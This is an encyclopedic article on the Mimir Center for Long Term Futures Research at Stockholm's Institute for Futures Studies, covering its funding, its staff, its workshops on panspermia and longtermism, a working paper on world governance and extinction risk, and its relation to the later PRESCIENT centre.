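# The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research: founding, funding and staff

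## The Institute and its research on future generations before 2023

The Mimir Center (in Swedish Mimercentret för långsiktig framtidsforskning) was a research environment on the long-term future of civilization at the Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier) in Stockholm. According to the Institute's activity report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2023*, the philosopher Karim Jebari led the center, and a grant of 11.2 million kronor, conveyed by the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving, funded it from 2023 to 2025. The Institute was much older than the center and had already won grants worth about fifty million kronor for research on future generations.

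### From government secretariat to independent foundation

In 1967 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences proposed a Swedish institute for futures studies. The plan leaned towards technology and the defence industry, and *Choosing Futures* (Andersson, 2006) describes objections to it from several sides. The mathematician Lars Ingelstam wanted futures studies to serve the public interest, which he equated with the Social Democratic government and its long-term aims. The Liberal Party wanted an institute independent of both business and government planning. The white-collar union federation TCO feared that experts would displace democratic decision-making. The government's version was adopted at first, but the institute today looks more like the one the Liberals wanted.

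In May 1971, Prime Minister Olof Palme appointed a working group chaired by Alva Myrdal, a cabinet minister and disarmament expert. Its members included a psychologist, a geographer, a historian, a military researcher and Ingelstam. The group submitted its report, *Att välja framtid* ("Choosing one's future"), in August 1972. One of the report's main arguments for futures studies was that a democratic state has a duty to represent future generations against the living, who do not necessarily act with the unborn in mind. The group also limited the field to things that public decisions could change. Andersson gives major climate changes as an example of what it excluded as beyond politics, although the Institute's largest project on future generations, half a century later, was about the climate.

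The government followed the group's advice. A Secretariat for Futures Studies began work in the autumn of 1973, answerable to the Prime Minister's Office and with Ingelstam as director. Institute for Futures Studies' *History of the Institute* gives the later steps: in 1980 the Secretariat became a unit of a research council, and in 1987 the government turned it into an independent institute. (Andersson calls it autonomous by 1978, which is hard to square with the Institute's own chronology.)

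The Institute is legally a foundation (*stiftelse*). It was first under the Prime Minister's Office and moved to the Ministry of Education in 1994/95, according to Institutet för framtidsstudier's annual accounts, *Årsredovisning 2019*. Although the Institute is independent, the government appoints all nine members of its board, and the board appoints the director.

The director matters more than in most research organisations. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *About us*, the director is both its executive and scientific leader, and writes a research programme and heads it for four to six years. Researchers join to work within that programme, often on money they have raised themselves. When the director changes, the subject can change too. Under Åke E. Andersson, from 1987, the Institute studied communications, knowledge and creativity. Lena Sommestad, from 1999, turned it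 towards an ageing population, and Joakim Palme, from 2002, towards welfare and public institutions. Peter Hedström's programme on large-scale social change moved to Linköping University when he left in 2014.

His successor was Gustaf Arrhenius, a professor of practical philosophy who had worked on population questions since his doctoral dissertation. Each of his predecessors had brought a field to the Institute, and the prominence of future people in its research under Arrhenius fits that pattern.

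His second programme at the Institute for Futures Studies covers 2021–2026 and has the English title "Humanity's path forward - democracy, technology, society, and future generations". Its projects fall under four research themes: Future Generations, the problems and possibilities of democracy, the social effects of new technologies, and the socially sustainable society. Each project has its own leader, funder, period and budget. Arrhenius and the philosopher Krister Bykvist headed the Future Generations theme. The Institute described it in its reports as primarily about climate change, with subjects including climate ethics, sustainable development and green growth.

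### State money and outside money

The Institute has core and external funding. Core funding is the yearly grant from the state budget. External funding comes from research councils, foundations and other donors, and researchers win it for particular projects, usually in competition.

The Institute's core funding from the state barely changed in the years before the current programme, from 19.96 million kronor in 2015 to 19.97 million in 2019. Over the same period, external research grants rose from 10.3 million to 36.5 million. The 2019 accounts list 32.4 million kronor in costs under core funding, of which 4.6 million went to research and nearly all the rest to rent, administration, computing, communication and management. These costs were well above the state grant, and the Institute covered part of the difference with the 7.3 million kronor in administrative fees it charged to external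 projects. External grants therefore helped pay the Institute's running costs as well as funding researchers. Despite the growth in these grants, the Institute made a loss of 3.9 million kronor in 2019.

By 2022, Institutet för framtidsstudier was running 53 externally funded projects and commissions and had a turnover of 60.6 million kronor, according to its *Verksamhetsrapport 2022*.

Two letters to the government give the clearest account of where the Institute's outside money came from. In October 2023, Arrhenius wrote in Institutet för framtidsstudier's *Synpunkter på regeringens forsknings- och innovationspolitik* (2023) that private organisations were paying for about a third of that year's research, much of it with money from international funders. He recommended this as a model for others, but also asked for more core funding, because an institute needs its own money to co-finance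 outside grants and to start research for which the councils have not yet set aside funds. Three months later, in Institutet för framtidsstudier's *Yttrande om SOU 2023:59 Ny myndighetsstruktur för finansiering av forskning och innovation* (2024), he put the external share of the budget at 70 per cent and added that most of the funders were state bodies. The two statements are compatible, since a few private donors can give large sums. But the figure of one third is for 2023, the Mimir Center's first year, and may not apply to earlier years.

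### Longtermism and existential risk

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. For example, a town burying toxic waste might have to choose between a cheap store that will hold for 500 years and an expensive one that will hold for 50,000. Someone who thinks only of the residents, their children and their grandchildren has little reason to pay more. A longtermist also counts the people a leak would poison in the year 3000 and afterwards, and will probably want the expensive store. A stronger version of the view holds that the very long run should guide most important decisions.

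An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would be one, but an earthquake that levels a capital city would not, because the survivors can rebuild.

The two ideas are often held together because extinction would take away every later generation at once, so anyone who gives those generations great weight will care a lot about even a small reduction in the chance of it. The Institute's philosophers knew well that this reasoning has a gap. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who works there on ethics between generations, described it in an interview in the Institute's 2022 report. If never existing harms nobody, and if the existence of humanity has no value in itself, then one can perhaps accept that humanity dies out, since it is unclear whom this would harm. To explain what would be bad about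 extinction, beyond the suffering and death of those alive at the time, one needs a view about the value of lives that never begin. That is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist, and which people.

### Four projects on people not yet born

Four projects under the Future Generations theme are the immediate background to the center. The details in the table come from the Institute's 2022 report.

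| Project | Leader | Funder | Years | Grant (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Ethics and Future Generations | Gustaf Arrhenius | Riksbankens Jubileumsfond | 2018–2023 | 40,930,000 |
| Sustainable Population | Gustaf Arrhenius | Global Challenges Foundation | 2021–2023 | 6,500,000 |
| Longtermism | Hilary Greaves | National Philanthropic Trust | 2022–2024 | 2,110,000 |
| The rational basis of longtermism | Joe Roussos | Longview | 2021–2022 | 518,977 |

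Climate Ethics and Future Generations was much larger than the other projects. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation that supports the humanities and social sciences, funded a group of 34 named members, including the philosopher John Broome and the economist Partha Dasgupta. They asked what the present generation should do about climate change, given that its choices affect how later people will live and determine who those people will be. For instance, they asked how much of the earth's natural resources we should save for people who will live long after we are dead.

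Arrhenius explained in the same interview why ordinary moral principles struggle here. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, says that people may do as they like so long as they harm no one. Suppose there are two possible futures with equally many people. In one, they have wonderful lives. In the other, their lives are barely worth living because we have squandered resources. Bringing about the second future seems clearly wrong. But our choices also affect who has children with whom, so the people in the bad future would never have existed if we had been careful. It is hard to say that we harmed them by giving them lives that are barely worth living, and if we did not, the harm principle permits the squandering. Arrhenius called that conclusion absurd. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it arises for almost any policy with effects a few generations off, whether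 or not one is a longtermist.

The group also did empirical work. In 2021 Malcolm Fairbrother, Arrhenius, Bykvist and Tim Campbell surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies that would limit climate change or reduce the national debt for the benefit of later generations. According to the Institute's 2023 report, people generally wanted to do good for future generations and were prepared to pay for it. These findings are evidence of public support, but they don't establish how much living people ought to pay. People thinking about the national debt also presumably have much nearer generations in mind than those of the year 50,000.

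Sustainable Population examined how many people the earth can sustainably support at a given level of well-being, and how the world could reach a stable or shrinking population. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded the work, which combined demography and environmental science with population ethics. The topic is long-term in the everyday sense, and nothing in the Institute's description of it requires a view about the next million years.

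The project led by Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, studied longtermism itself. In 2022 the Institute described it as a study of the possibility that most important decisions should take account of their consequences in the very long run, as opposed to those within five years or even the decision-maker's lifetime, and referred to the argument for *strong* longtermism. A milder description a year later omitted the words "strong" and "most important decisions" and referred only to the possibility of taking very long-run consequences into account when making decisions. The project period was also shortened from 2022–2024 to 2022–2023, while the funding stayed the same. The Institute gave no reason for either change, and the change in wording may have been merely editorial.

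Roussos took up a difficulty that any longtermist has to face. Over thousands or millions of years, people are uncertain about what their actions will lead to, about which possibilities exist at all, and about which option is right. He studied how a rational decision-maker should handle such uncertainty, and changes in it, above all for events with a very low probability and very high stakes. A little arithmetic shows why those cases are awkward. On the usual method of multiplying value by probability, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain:

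0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000.

If the true probability is one in a hundred million, the same gamble is worth only ten lives. The whole comparison depends on this probability. Researchers can estimate the chance of an earthquake or a car crash from past records, but there may be no such records for an event in the distant future.

The Institute was already studying the far future by 2021, two years before the Mimir Center's grant began, with money from donors willing to fund work explicitly on longtermism. Longview, evidently Longview Philanthropy, advises donors who want to improve the long-term future. The National Philanthropic Trust is an American charity through which private donors direct their gifts, so the report may not name whoever chose the project. Institute for Futures Studies' *Funding* still lists the trust among the Institute's funders for 2025, along with Riksbankens Jubileumsfond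 and the Global Challenges Foundation.

The two projects with longtermism in their titles account for only about 2.6 million of the 50 million kronor in the table, or about five per cent. The center's grant alone was more than four times their combined funding.

The projects had researchers in common. Greaves, Roussos and Jebari all belonged to the climate ethics group, and Roussos and Jebari also worked on Sustainable Population. Katie Steele, another member of the climate group and a professor at the Australian National University, gave an open seminar on longtermism at the Institute in September 2022. These links are good evidence of a common circle of researchers with overlapping interests, but they don't show that one grant led to another, and the Institute's descriptions of the projects draw no such connection. The Institute did not announce the Mimir Center in its report for 2022.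 Under Future Generations, it listed three other projects due to start in 2023, on the ethics of coordination, emotions about the climate, and public attitudes to political institutions for future generations.

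## The 2023 grant, the stated purpose and the center's place in the Institute

The Mimir Center first appears in the 2023 activity report of Institutet för framtidsstudier, with a project period of 2023–2025. The 2022 report does not list it, so the Institute probably did not yet have the funding when it compiled that report. The award date is not public. In the foreword to the 2023 report, Gustaf Arrhenius wrote that the Institute had won a record number of new grants that year, worth 106 million kronor in total. He highlighted two six-year grants from the Swedish Research Council but did not mention the center. If the center's grant was among that year's awards, it made up about a tenth of the total.

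The report for 2023 describes the center as "planned" (*en planerad forskningsmiljö*, a planned research environment) and sets out its work in the future tense, but this wording may already have been out of date by the end of 2023. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025) repeats the same paragraph, including "planned", for a year in which the center was plainly at work. In that report's foreword, Arrhenius credited the center with findings on how to reduce existential risks. In the 2024 report, "planned" was almost certainly old text that nobody had updated.

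The center's grant period began in 2023, but the earliest mentions found outside the Institute's own reports are from the spring of 2024. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, mentioned the center in a blog post on 19 April, and it co-sponsored a workshop in Hong Kong in June. No launch announcement has been found to settle when the center started, but it was active by the first half of 2024.

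### The grant and its intermediary

The Institute gave the Mimir Center's grant as 11,200,000 kronor and its source as "Bidrag förmedlat av Effective Giving" (a grant conveyed by Effective Giving). The Swedish verb *förmedla* means to pass something on or to arrange it between two parties. The foreword to the 2024 report has a similar phrase, "Finansierat via Effective Giving" (financed via Effective Giving). For most projects, the Institute just names the funder, such as Riksbankens Jubileumsfond or the research council Formas.

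Both phrases refer to an intermediary. Effective Giving advises wealthy donors and helps them make grants, so the 11.2 million kronor presumably came from one or more of its clients. (It is not the Swedish charity Ge Effektivt, whose name means nearly the same thing.) The Institute's project entries do not identify the original donor. They also do not indicate whether the donor or the Institute made the first approach, or whether the money came with conditions about what to study.

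Spread evenly over three years, the grant comes to about 3.7 million kronor a year. The Institute reported total research activity of 62 million kronor in 2023 and 74 million in 2024, so the center would have accounted for about six per cent in the first year and five per cent in the second. The Institute had 74 projects in 2024, averaging about one million kronor each, so the center was a large project by the Institute's standards.

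The table compares the grant with the other large grants under the Future Generations theme in 2024, and with the political scientist Eva Erman's project on AI in the public sector, which belonged to the theme on new technologies. The last column shows each grant divided by the number of calendar years in its period.

| Project | Funder | Years | Grant (kronor) | Per year (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
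| Transformative partnerships 2030 | Formas | 2020–2025 | 19,998,258 | 3.3 |
| Automating authority (Erman) | Swedish Research Council | 2024–2030 | 17,389,002 | 2.5 |
| Mimir Center | Conveyed by Effective Giving | 2023–2025 | 11,200,000 | 3.7 |
| Ethics of coordination | Riksbankens Jubileumsfond | 2023–2026 | 10,902,000 | 2.7 |
| Popular solutions to climate change | Formas | 2024–2028 | 9,966,491 | 2.0 |
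| Conservative climate justice | Formas | 2024–2028 | 9,936,300 | 2.0 |

Erman's grant was more than one and a half times as large as the center's in total, but smaller per year. It is still smaller per year if hers is counted as a six-year project, as Arrhenius describes it, which raises her annual figure to 2.9 million kronor. These annual figures are rough because the Institute does not publish starting months or actual spending. The center's grant was also much smaller than the one for Climate Ethics and Future Generations, which ended in 2023 and had averaged 6.8 million kronor a year.

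The Institute listed Karim Jebari as the center's leader, along with eight other members. Divided equally, the grant of 3.7 million kronor would have given each of them about 415,000 kronor a year, before any deduction for the Institute's administrative fees. A full-time researcher costs a Swedish employer much more than that in salary, payroll taxes and premises, so most of the nine must have worked on the center's questions part-time or drawn most of their pay from elsewhere.

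### Twelve subjects, from space to emulated brains

The center's stated mission was to carry out "world leading, rigorous academic basic research" on the long-term future of civilization, in the English wording of the Institute for Futures Studies' *Research projects*. Basic research aims at understanding and need not have an immediate use. The Swedish entry adds that the center would help to map possible futures, and names the subjects it would explore in its first years:

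- the management of space beyond the earth
- the climate crisis
- planetary boundaries
- systemic vulnerabilities
- stagnation
- social collapse
- lasting disorder
- relations between humans and animals
- great uncertainty
- decision-making and strategic planning
- personal identity
- emulated brains

The Institute did not explain why it chose these twelve or how they fit together. Some were close to work it was already doing. For example, the Sustainable Population project had studied two planetary boundaries, which are limits beyond which human pressure on the climate, land or other natural systems becomes dangerous. The climate limit can be expressed as a carbon budget. To keep warming below two degrees, humanity could emit only about another 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, which would take about two decades at the current rate.

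A civilization can go wrong through stagnation, collapse or lasting disorder without being attacked. A stagnant society could be peaceful and fairly rich but stop improving. Dean Spears, an economist in the Sustainable Population project, gave one reason to think this could happen. People make innovations and discoveries, he wrote in the *New York Times* in September 2023, so a world with fewer people may lose some of the potential that has driven progress. A collapse would be worse, but its effect on the very long run depends heavily on whether the survivors recover. That may be why the list includes lasting disorder separately, though the Institute did not define the term.

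Systemic vulnerabilities are weaknesses that allow one failure to cause others. For example, a power cut could stop the water pumps, and the lack of water could then close hospitals.

Someone planning for the year 5000 faces great uncertainty because they can't list the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, as someone rolling a die can. Great uncertainty was also the subject of Joe Roussos's earlier project on longtermism.

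The last two subjects are the most speculative. An emulated brain would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, and the original person went on living, there would be two candidates for being the same person, with the same memories up to the moment of copying and different experiences afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be that person, which affects whether emulation would be a way to survive death or only to leave behind someone very similar.

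The list does not name pandemics, nuclear war or artificial intelligence, which are common topics in existential risk research. Some of them could fit under social collapse or systemic vulnerabilities, so the center was free to study them. The entry also does not use the terms "longtermism" or "existential risk", although both suit the stated mission. The Institute may have wanted to avoid committing the center to a contested moral view, or it may equally have chosen plainer words for general Swedish readers.

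### Artificial intelligence in another theme

By 2023 the Institute was interested in AI. In the foreword to that year's report, Arrhenius discussed how the public had discovered large language models through ChatGPT, and noted that several researchers attached to the Institute had joined an international appeal about the risks. But the Institute grouped its AI projects mostly under the theme on the social effects of new technologies.

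Five AI projects ran under that theme in 2024, according to the Institute's 2024 report. Their grants came to about 31.5 million kronor, nearly three times the center's. Erman's project received more than half of that money. Its six researchers were to examine, in five sub-studies, how public bodies use AI to make decisions, how accurate those decisions are, and when such use is democratically legitimate. Three of the other projects dealt with the spread of AI applications, a Swedish municipality's use of a robot to assess job applicants, and the politics of AI in health care. The fourth was for an anthology on algorithms in public decisions.

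These questions are mostly about systems that already exist or soon will. The project in the theme closest to the center's time scale was philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi's Cogito Machina, due to start in 2025 with 5 million kronor. Hattiangadi was to ask what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, what a system needs to have it, and how to tell when it is about to emerge.

The people were less strictly divided than the projects. Jebari and the engineer Emma Engström belonged to both the center and Erman's project. AI also came up at the center's Hong Kong workshop, where Anders Sandberg, a member of the center, gave a talk called "Law, AI, and Leviathan". AI's absence from the planned subjects therefore reflects how the Institute had divided up its funding applications and themes, and is weak evidence of what the center's members thought mattered for the long-term future.

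### Why Sweden?

The Institute's entries for the center contain no argument for having such a center in Sweden. In its mission statement, the center aims to lead the world academically, an ambition it could pursue anywhere.

It would not have been hard to make a case for placing the center at the Institute. The Institute had studied the future since 1973, partly on the ground that a democratic state ought to represent people not yet born, and it already employed many of the philosophers the center would need. Arrhenius wrote in the 2023 report that he had tried since 2014 to make the Institute a global node for research on decisive questions about the future. That is an argument for strengthening the Institute in general, and he did not connect it to the center.

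Häggström (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, placed the center in an international context instead. The Future of Humanity Institute, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a research group at Oxford that worked on humanity's long-term prospects. It closed on 16 April 2024. Three days later Häggström named the Mimir Center among the organisations it had helped to inspire, along with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the American Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He did not explain how it had inspired them, but the claim is plausible for the Mimir Center because the subjects overlap and Sandberg had been at the Oxford institute almost from the start. On this view the Mimir Center was the Swedish member of an international group of related organisations, which explains its character better than any national need does.

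The Institute for Futures Studies made a different case for a later centre, on emerging technologies. The Institute's *PRESCIENT* includes an explicit national argument that the societies that understand transformative technology earliest will be best able to handle it, and that the centre should help make Sweden one of them.

### A project called a center

The Institute lists the Mimir Center as it does any other project, with a leader, members, a funder, a period and a grant. In *Karim Jebari*, a profile on the Institute's website, Jebari likewise called it "a major research project" that he had recently led. In *AI-etik, panspermi och okända okändheter*, Waldemar Ingdahl (2024) described it as a research environment within the Institute and Jebari as its initiator. Ingdahl also wrote articles for the Institute's 2024 report, so his description is informed but not wholly independent.

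The phrase "research environment" had no fixed meaning at the Institute. The stated aim of Erman's project was also to create an interdisciplinary research environment, and nobody called that a center. The Institute did explain what it meant by a research *consortium*, in connection with 4C, a large group studying organised crime. Besides producing results, a consortium should build a lasting structure for future research in its field. The project entries don't explain the word "center" in a similar way.

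Those entries and Jebari's profile also don't mention a separate board, a budget beyond the grant, or a separate legal identity. The Institute, an independent research foundation, was the legal body, and the grant presumably went into its accounts. Arrhenius was director of the Institute, co-head of the Future Generations theme and an ordinary member of the center, so Jebari led a project that included his own director.

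The Institute also kept some of its work on the distant future outside the center. In 2023 and 2024, Jebari led a study for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority on the final storage of spent nuclear fuel. It dealt with how to design institutions that can pay for preserving knowledge about the fuel and pass that knowledge down through the generations. Four of the center's members, including Jebari, took part, but the Institute listed the study as a separate project with its own budget of 540,000 kronor. If the center had been an ordinary department, the study would probably have been part of it.

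The name did give the center an identity that outsiders could recognise. Kobe University's *HKCRC–Mimir–P.I.E. Workshop on Ethics, Technology, and the Future* (2024) includes the center in the title of the Hong Kong meeting and lists it as a supporter, on the same level as the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre and Kobe's Project Innovative Ethics. Lingnan University (2024), which hosted the event, called it the beginning of a collaboration between the three. A common name probably made it easier to present nine people with separate research interests as one partner. But the name did not need to include the word "center", since the partner from Kobe was called a project.

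PRESCIENT has a more formal structure than the Mimir Center, at least on paper, because the Institute has published rules for how it should work. The governance section of its description includes a public-interest charter, a plan to rely mainly on long-term grants, and neutrality clauses for work with companies and other organisations. PRESCIENT is still part of the Institute and not a separate legal body.

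Even a well-known center depends on the larger organisation that hosts it. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money and hiring in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. There is no sign of such a conflict in Stockholm, where the host institute's director was a member of the Mimir Center. The center's weak point was its funding, since the host's entries list a single grant, with 2025 as its final year.

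## The researchers, their work and what followed the grant

The Mimir Center had nine researchers, most of whom worked on ethics or decision theory. The table lists their fields and other projects in 2024, mainly from the Institute for Futures Studies' activity report for that year.

| Member | Field and role | Other projects at the Institute in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Karim Jebari | Philosophy; leader of the center | Nuclear waste (leader); AI in the public sector; Expanding Minds – Together |
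| Gustaf Arrhenius | Practical philosophy; director of the Institute | New ways to communicate research (leader); nuclear waste; Expanding Minds – Together |
| Andrea Asker | Not given | None listed |
| Tim Campbell | Ethics | Ethics of coordination |
| Emma Engström | Engineering and environmental modelling | AI in the public sector; predicting the spread of AI; nuclear waste |
| Julia Mosquera | Ethics | Disability and new technologies (leader); climate emotions |
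| Joe Roussos | Decision theory | Expertise in crises (leader); nuclear waste |
| Anders Sandberg | Computer science | None listed |
| H. Orri Stefánsson | Decision theory | None listed |

At least four of the nine (Arrhenius, Campbell, Jebari and Roussos) came from the large climate ethics project. Engström took part in the April 2024 closing workshop of the Sustainable Population project, which was part of the Institute's other work on future generations.

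Sandberg came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where The Conversation, a news site on which academics write, lists him as a James Martin Research Fellow. The university set up the institute in 2005 for an initial three years, according to its *FHI Final Report*. The institute mixed philosophers with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. It is unclear when Sandberg moved to Stockholm. He was travelling with the center's researchers by June 2024, two months after the Oxford institute closed, but he may have joined the center while he still had his post at Oxford.

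The center also had a research assistant, Julia Adler. In her profile at the Institute for Futures Studies, she said her job covered planning, administration, the budget, literature reviews and communication. She was writing her master's thesis in political science at Stockholm University as part of the project. She also gave a talk, helped to organise a workshop and co-wrote a paper.

The Institute for Futures Studies also has nearly forty affiliated researchers, but its *Affiliated Researchers* does not connect any of them to the center. One of them, the zoological ecologist Patrik Lindenfors, took part in one of the center's workshops, but that does not make him a member. Olle Häggström is also an affiliate of the Institute, so he was not a complete outsider when he counted the center among the organisations that the Oxford institute had inspired.

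### Nine names on a small budget

Mosquera's project on disability and new technologies gives a rough idea of how many full-time researchers the center could have paid for. The project received 3.4 million kronor for 2024–2027, or about 850,000 a year, and she was its only listed member. At that rate, nine researchers would have cost 7.6 million kronor a year, twice what the center had. The center's grant would have paid for just over four, and probably fewer, because Mosquera had other projects in those years and presumably did not work full-time on this one.

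The members' other commitments also suggest that most of them were part-time. Six of the nine had at least one other project at the Institute in 2024. Roussos, for example, led a project worth 4.1 million kronor on how governments should use expert advice in a crisis, when experts often disagree and are sometimes wrong. Arrhenius was running the Institute, which had 108 employees.

Asker, Sandberg and Stefánsson had no other listed project that year. Any of them could have worked full-time for the center or held a post at a university. The Institute does not publish working hours, so it is impossible to say how the center divided its money between them.

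### Animals, space and two workshops

The Hong Kong workshop in June 2024 lasted two days and was also open to people online, according to its PhilEvents listing, *Workshop on Ethics, Technology, and the Future*. Lingnan University counted ten talks, while Kobe University's programme lists nine, five of them by people from the center: Sandberg, Roussos, Mosquera, Adler and Jebari.

Adler spoke about the effects of climate change on democracy, and Jebari about the value of animal welfare. Roussos's title was "Unawareness, longtermism and pure time discounting". Unawareness, in decision theory, means that some possibilities have not even occurred to the person deciding. Pure time discounting means giving people's welfare less weight simply because it lies further in the future. Even a small discount has large effects over long periods. At one per cent a year, a person's welfare 500 years from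 now counts for less than one per cent of the same welfare today:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007.

Someone who accepts that discount has little reason to be a longtermist, so most longtermists reject it.

Mosquera's subject was accidental panspermia, the unintended spread of life from one planet to another. It came up again three days after the Hong Kong meeting, at a workshop on animals, space and long-term well-being that she and Adler organised for the center. Participants, including experts in astrobiology, biology and philosophy, asked whether people exploring space might accidentally carry conscious life to other planets, for instance through leaking bacteria.

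A bacterium presumably feels nothing, but if it survives and evolves, its descendants might eventually include animals that can suffer. A careless landing could then lead to more suffering than has ever occurred on earth, or to a great many good lives. Whether that would be good or bad depends on what the animals' lives are like and on whether it is good to create a life that is worth living. The second question belongs to population ethics, a field in which Arrhenius and Campbell, who both attended, had already worked.

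The group also discussed directed panspermia, in which people spread life on purpose, and what values our descendants should follow if they can one day design whole biospheres. These discussions help make sense of why the center's planned subjects include both relations between humans and animals and the management of space, since managing space raises the question of which animals, if any, should live there.

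### World government and the time of perils

The center's clearest written result is a working paper published by the Institute the following year, which lists the center as its producer. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) defends the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now, will stay high for a few centuries and, if humanity survives, will then fall permanently to a very low level. Few people in the field dispute that the risk is unusually high now, so the paper concentrates on the fall. It argues first that several theories of international relations predict a world system of governance, meaning global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with accepted authority and make cooperation easier. This could be a world state or a close union of countries. Second, it argues that such a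 system would reduce the risk of extinction because great powers would be less likely to fight a nuclear war and would have less reason to rush dangerous weapons and technologies into use, and because countries could act together against pandemics and climate change.

The hypothesis matters because the value of preventing extinction today depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Jebari and Adler cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at one in six. If that risk never fell, the chance of lasting another thousand years would be

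(5/6)^10 ≈ 0.16,

and humanity could expect to complete only five more centuries. Removing the whole of this century's risk would add just one century to that figure. Suppose instead that the risk is one in six for two centuries and then drops to one in 10,000 per century (an invented number, to show the effect). Removing this century's risk would now add nearly 1,400 centuries.

Each theory offers a different reason to expect a world system. Some realists, who think that states mainly seek security, argue that nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous for states to remain without a common authority. One of them, Daniel Deudney, favours requiring several separate bodies to agree before anyone can use such weapons. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, thinks that people and nations want recognition as equals so badly that only a world state, which can guarantee it, will be stable. He guesses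 that one will form in about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes practically impossible. The paper's evidence that this could happen within centuries is the growth of trade from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022.

Jebari and Adler do not choose between these theories, and their argument requires only one of them to be right. But a survey of scholars who predict a world system cannot show how likely such a system is, and the theories conflict on basic points.

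The philosopher David Thorstad had already considered whether world unity would end the time of perils. The United States has about four per cent of the world's population, so he reckoned a world government would have roughly twenty times as much reason as the US government to protect humanity. He did not think that would reassure someone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would be ending the rivalry that makes states dangerous to one another. This seems right. Soviet scientists developed facilities for producing up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox to compete with other powers, not because their government cared too little about the world's population.

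John Mearsheimer's objection is harder to answer. He holds that states will never peacefully submit to global institutions, because powerful states use them as tools, and that no state can conquer the world, because the oceans are in the way. The paper argues that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyber warfare have made the oceans less of a barrier. It responds to his claim about institutions only by noting that liberals disagree. Yet if he is right about institutions, a world system could come about only through conquest, which would probably involve the kind of war the system is supposed to prevent.

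The paper also deals only with extinction. A world government might reduce the risk of extinction and still turn into a tyranny that nobody could overthrow or flee, which would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. Whether world government would improve the long-term future depends on that danger too.

Praising the center's findings in his foreword to the 2024 report, Arrhenius wrote that a global system of governance could radically reduce existential risks. His claim closely matches the paper's subject but is bolder than its conclusions. Jebari and Adler say the size of the reduction is hard to predict. They also say their argument makes it more likely that humanity will survive the next centuries and perhaps millennia, but may do little to show that it will last a billion years.

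### After the grant period

Jebari describes his leadership of the center in the past tense, but he also writes that he is developing an educational board game "within the framework of Mimir", so at least one project continued under the center's name. The game is meant to communicate important research findings to policymakers.

Most of Jebari's other current work is on subjects closer to the present. He is writing a popular science book about how the climate crisis interacts with security policy. In Erman's project on AI in the public sector, he is studying the future of work, automated decisions and the unstated assumptions in debates about superintelligence.

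No renewal of the grant or final report on the center has been found, and neither has the Institute for Futures Studies' activity report for 2025, where one would expect an account of the center's work that year. In November 2026 the Institute still listed the center as an active project, with the dates 2023–2025. This is weak evidence that the center was still running, because the same list included five other projects whose periods had ended in 2025.

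The Institute for Futures Studies sorts the list by grant size, and the center appeared between projects with grants of 12.0 million and 10.9 million kronor, where its original 11.2 million would put it. A large new grant should have moved it up, unless the Institute had not updated the order or had listed the new money separately. The ten items in the Institute's *News* from May to November 2026 do not mention the center, though research projects often end without an announcement.

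Sandberg had a separate project in 2025, funded by the Sätila Foundation. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The technology futures and limits project* describes an attempt to work out what technology can ultimately do, using mathematical models and case studies, including AI and whole brain emulation. The main aim was basic research on "humanity's long-term options". That is very close to the center's own mission, and the center listed brain emulation among its subjects, but the Institute does not describe the project as part of the center. If the Institute's list is in the right order, the grant was between about 460,000 and 730,000 kronor, less than the cost of one researcher for a year on the Mosquera comparison.

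### PRESCIENT

PRESCIENT, the Centre for Prediction, Research and Evaluation of Societal Consequences in Emerging New Technologies, is a later centre at the Institute for Futures Studies. Arrhenius leads it with Pontus Strimling, a professor of analytical sociology. It has twice as many named researchers as the Mimir Center had members. It mainly studies AI, but also covers biotechnology, synthetic biology, quantum computing and advanced robotics.

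PRESCIENT is meant to combine four kinds of work. Modellers will forecast how new technologies affect jobs, inequality and the economy, and state how uncertain the forecasts are. Philosophers and political theorists will assess which possible futures are desirable. Policy researchers will turn the results into scenarios and recommendations, and engineers in a laboratory at the centre will build software and other tools that outsiders can try. For instance, economists might estimate how many office jobs a new AI system will replace, ethicists might consider who should bear the losses, and engineers might then build a simulation that a ministry could use to compare policies.

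Six of the Mimir Center's nine members are among PRESCIENT's eighteen named researchers: Arrhenius, Engström, Jebari, Roussos, Sandberg and Stefánsson. The Institute does not call PRESCIENT a successor to the Mimir Center, and its description of PRESCIENT does not mention the center. The overlap is less striking because the Institute's researchers commonly belong to several projects at once and twelve of the eighteen had not been members of the center.

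The two also differ in purpose. The Mimir Center was meant to do basic research on the long-term future of civilization, whereas PRESCIENT addresses questions that matter over decades and intends to measure its success partly by how often legislation and government reports cite its work. A decision theorist such as Roussos can work on great uncertainty in either setting, but PRESCIENT's description leaves out much of what made the Mimir Center unusual, such as research on animals on other planets and on whether a copied brain is the same person.

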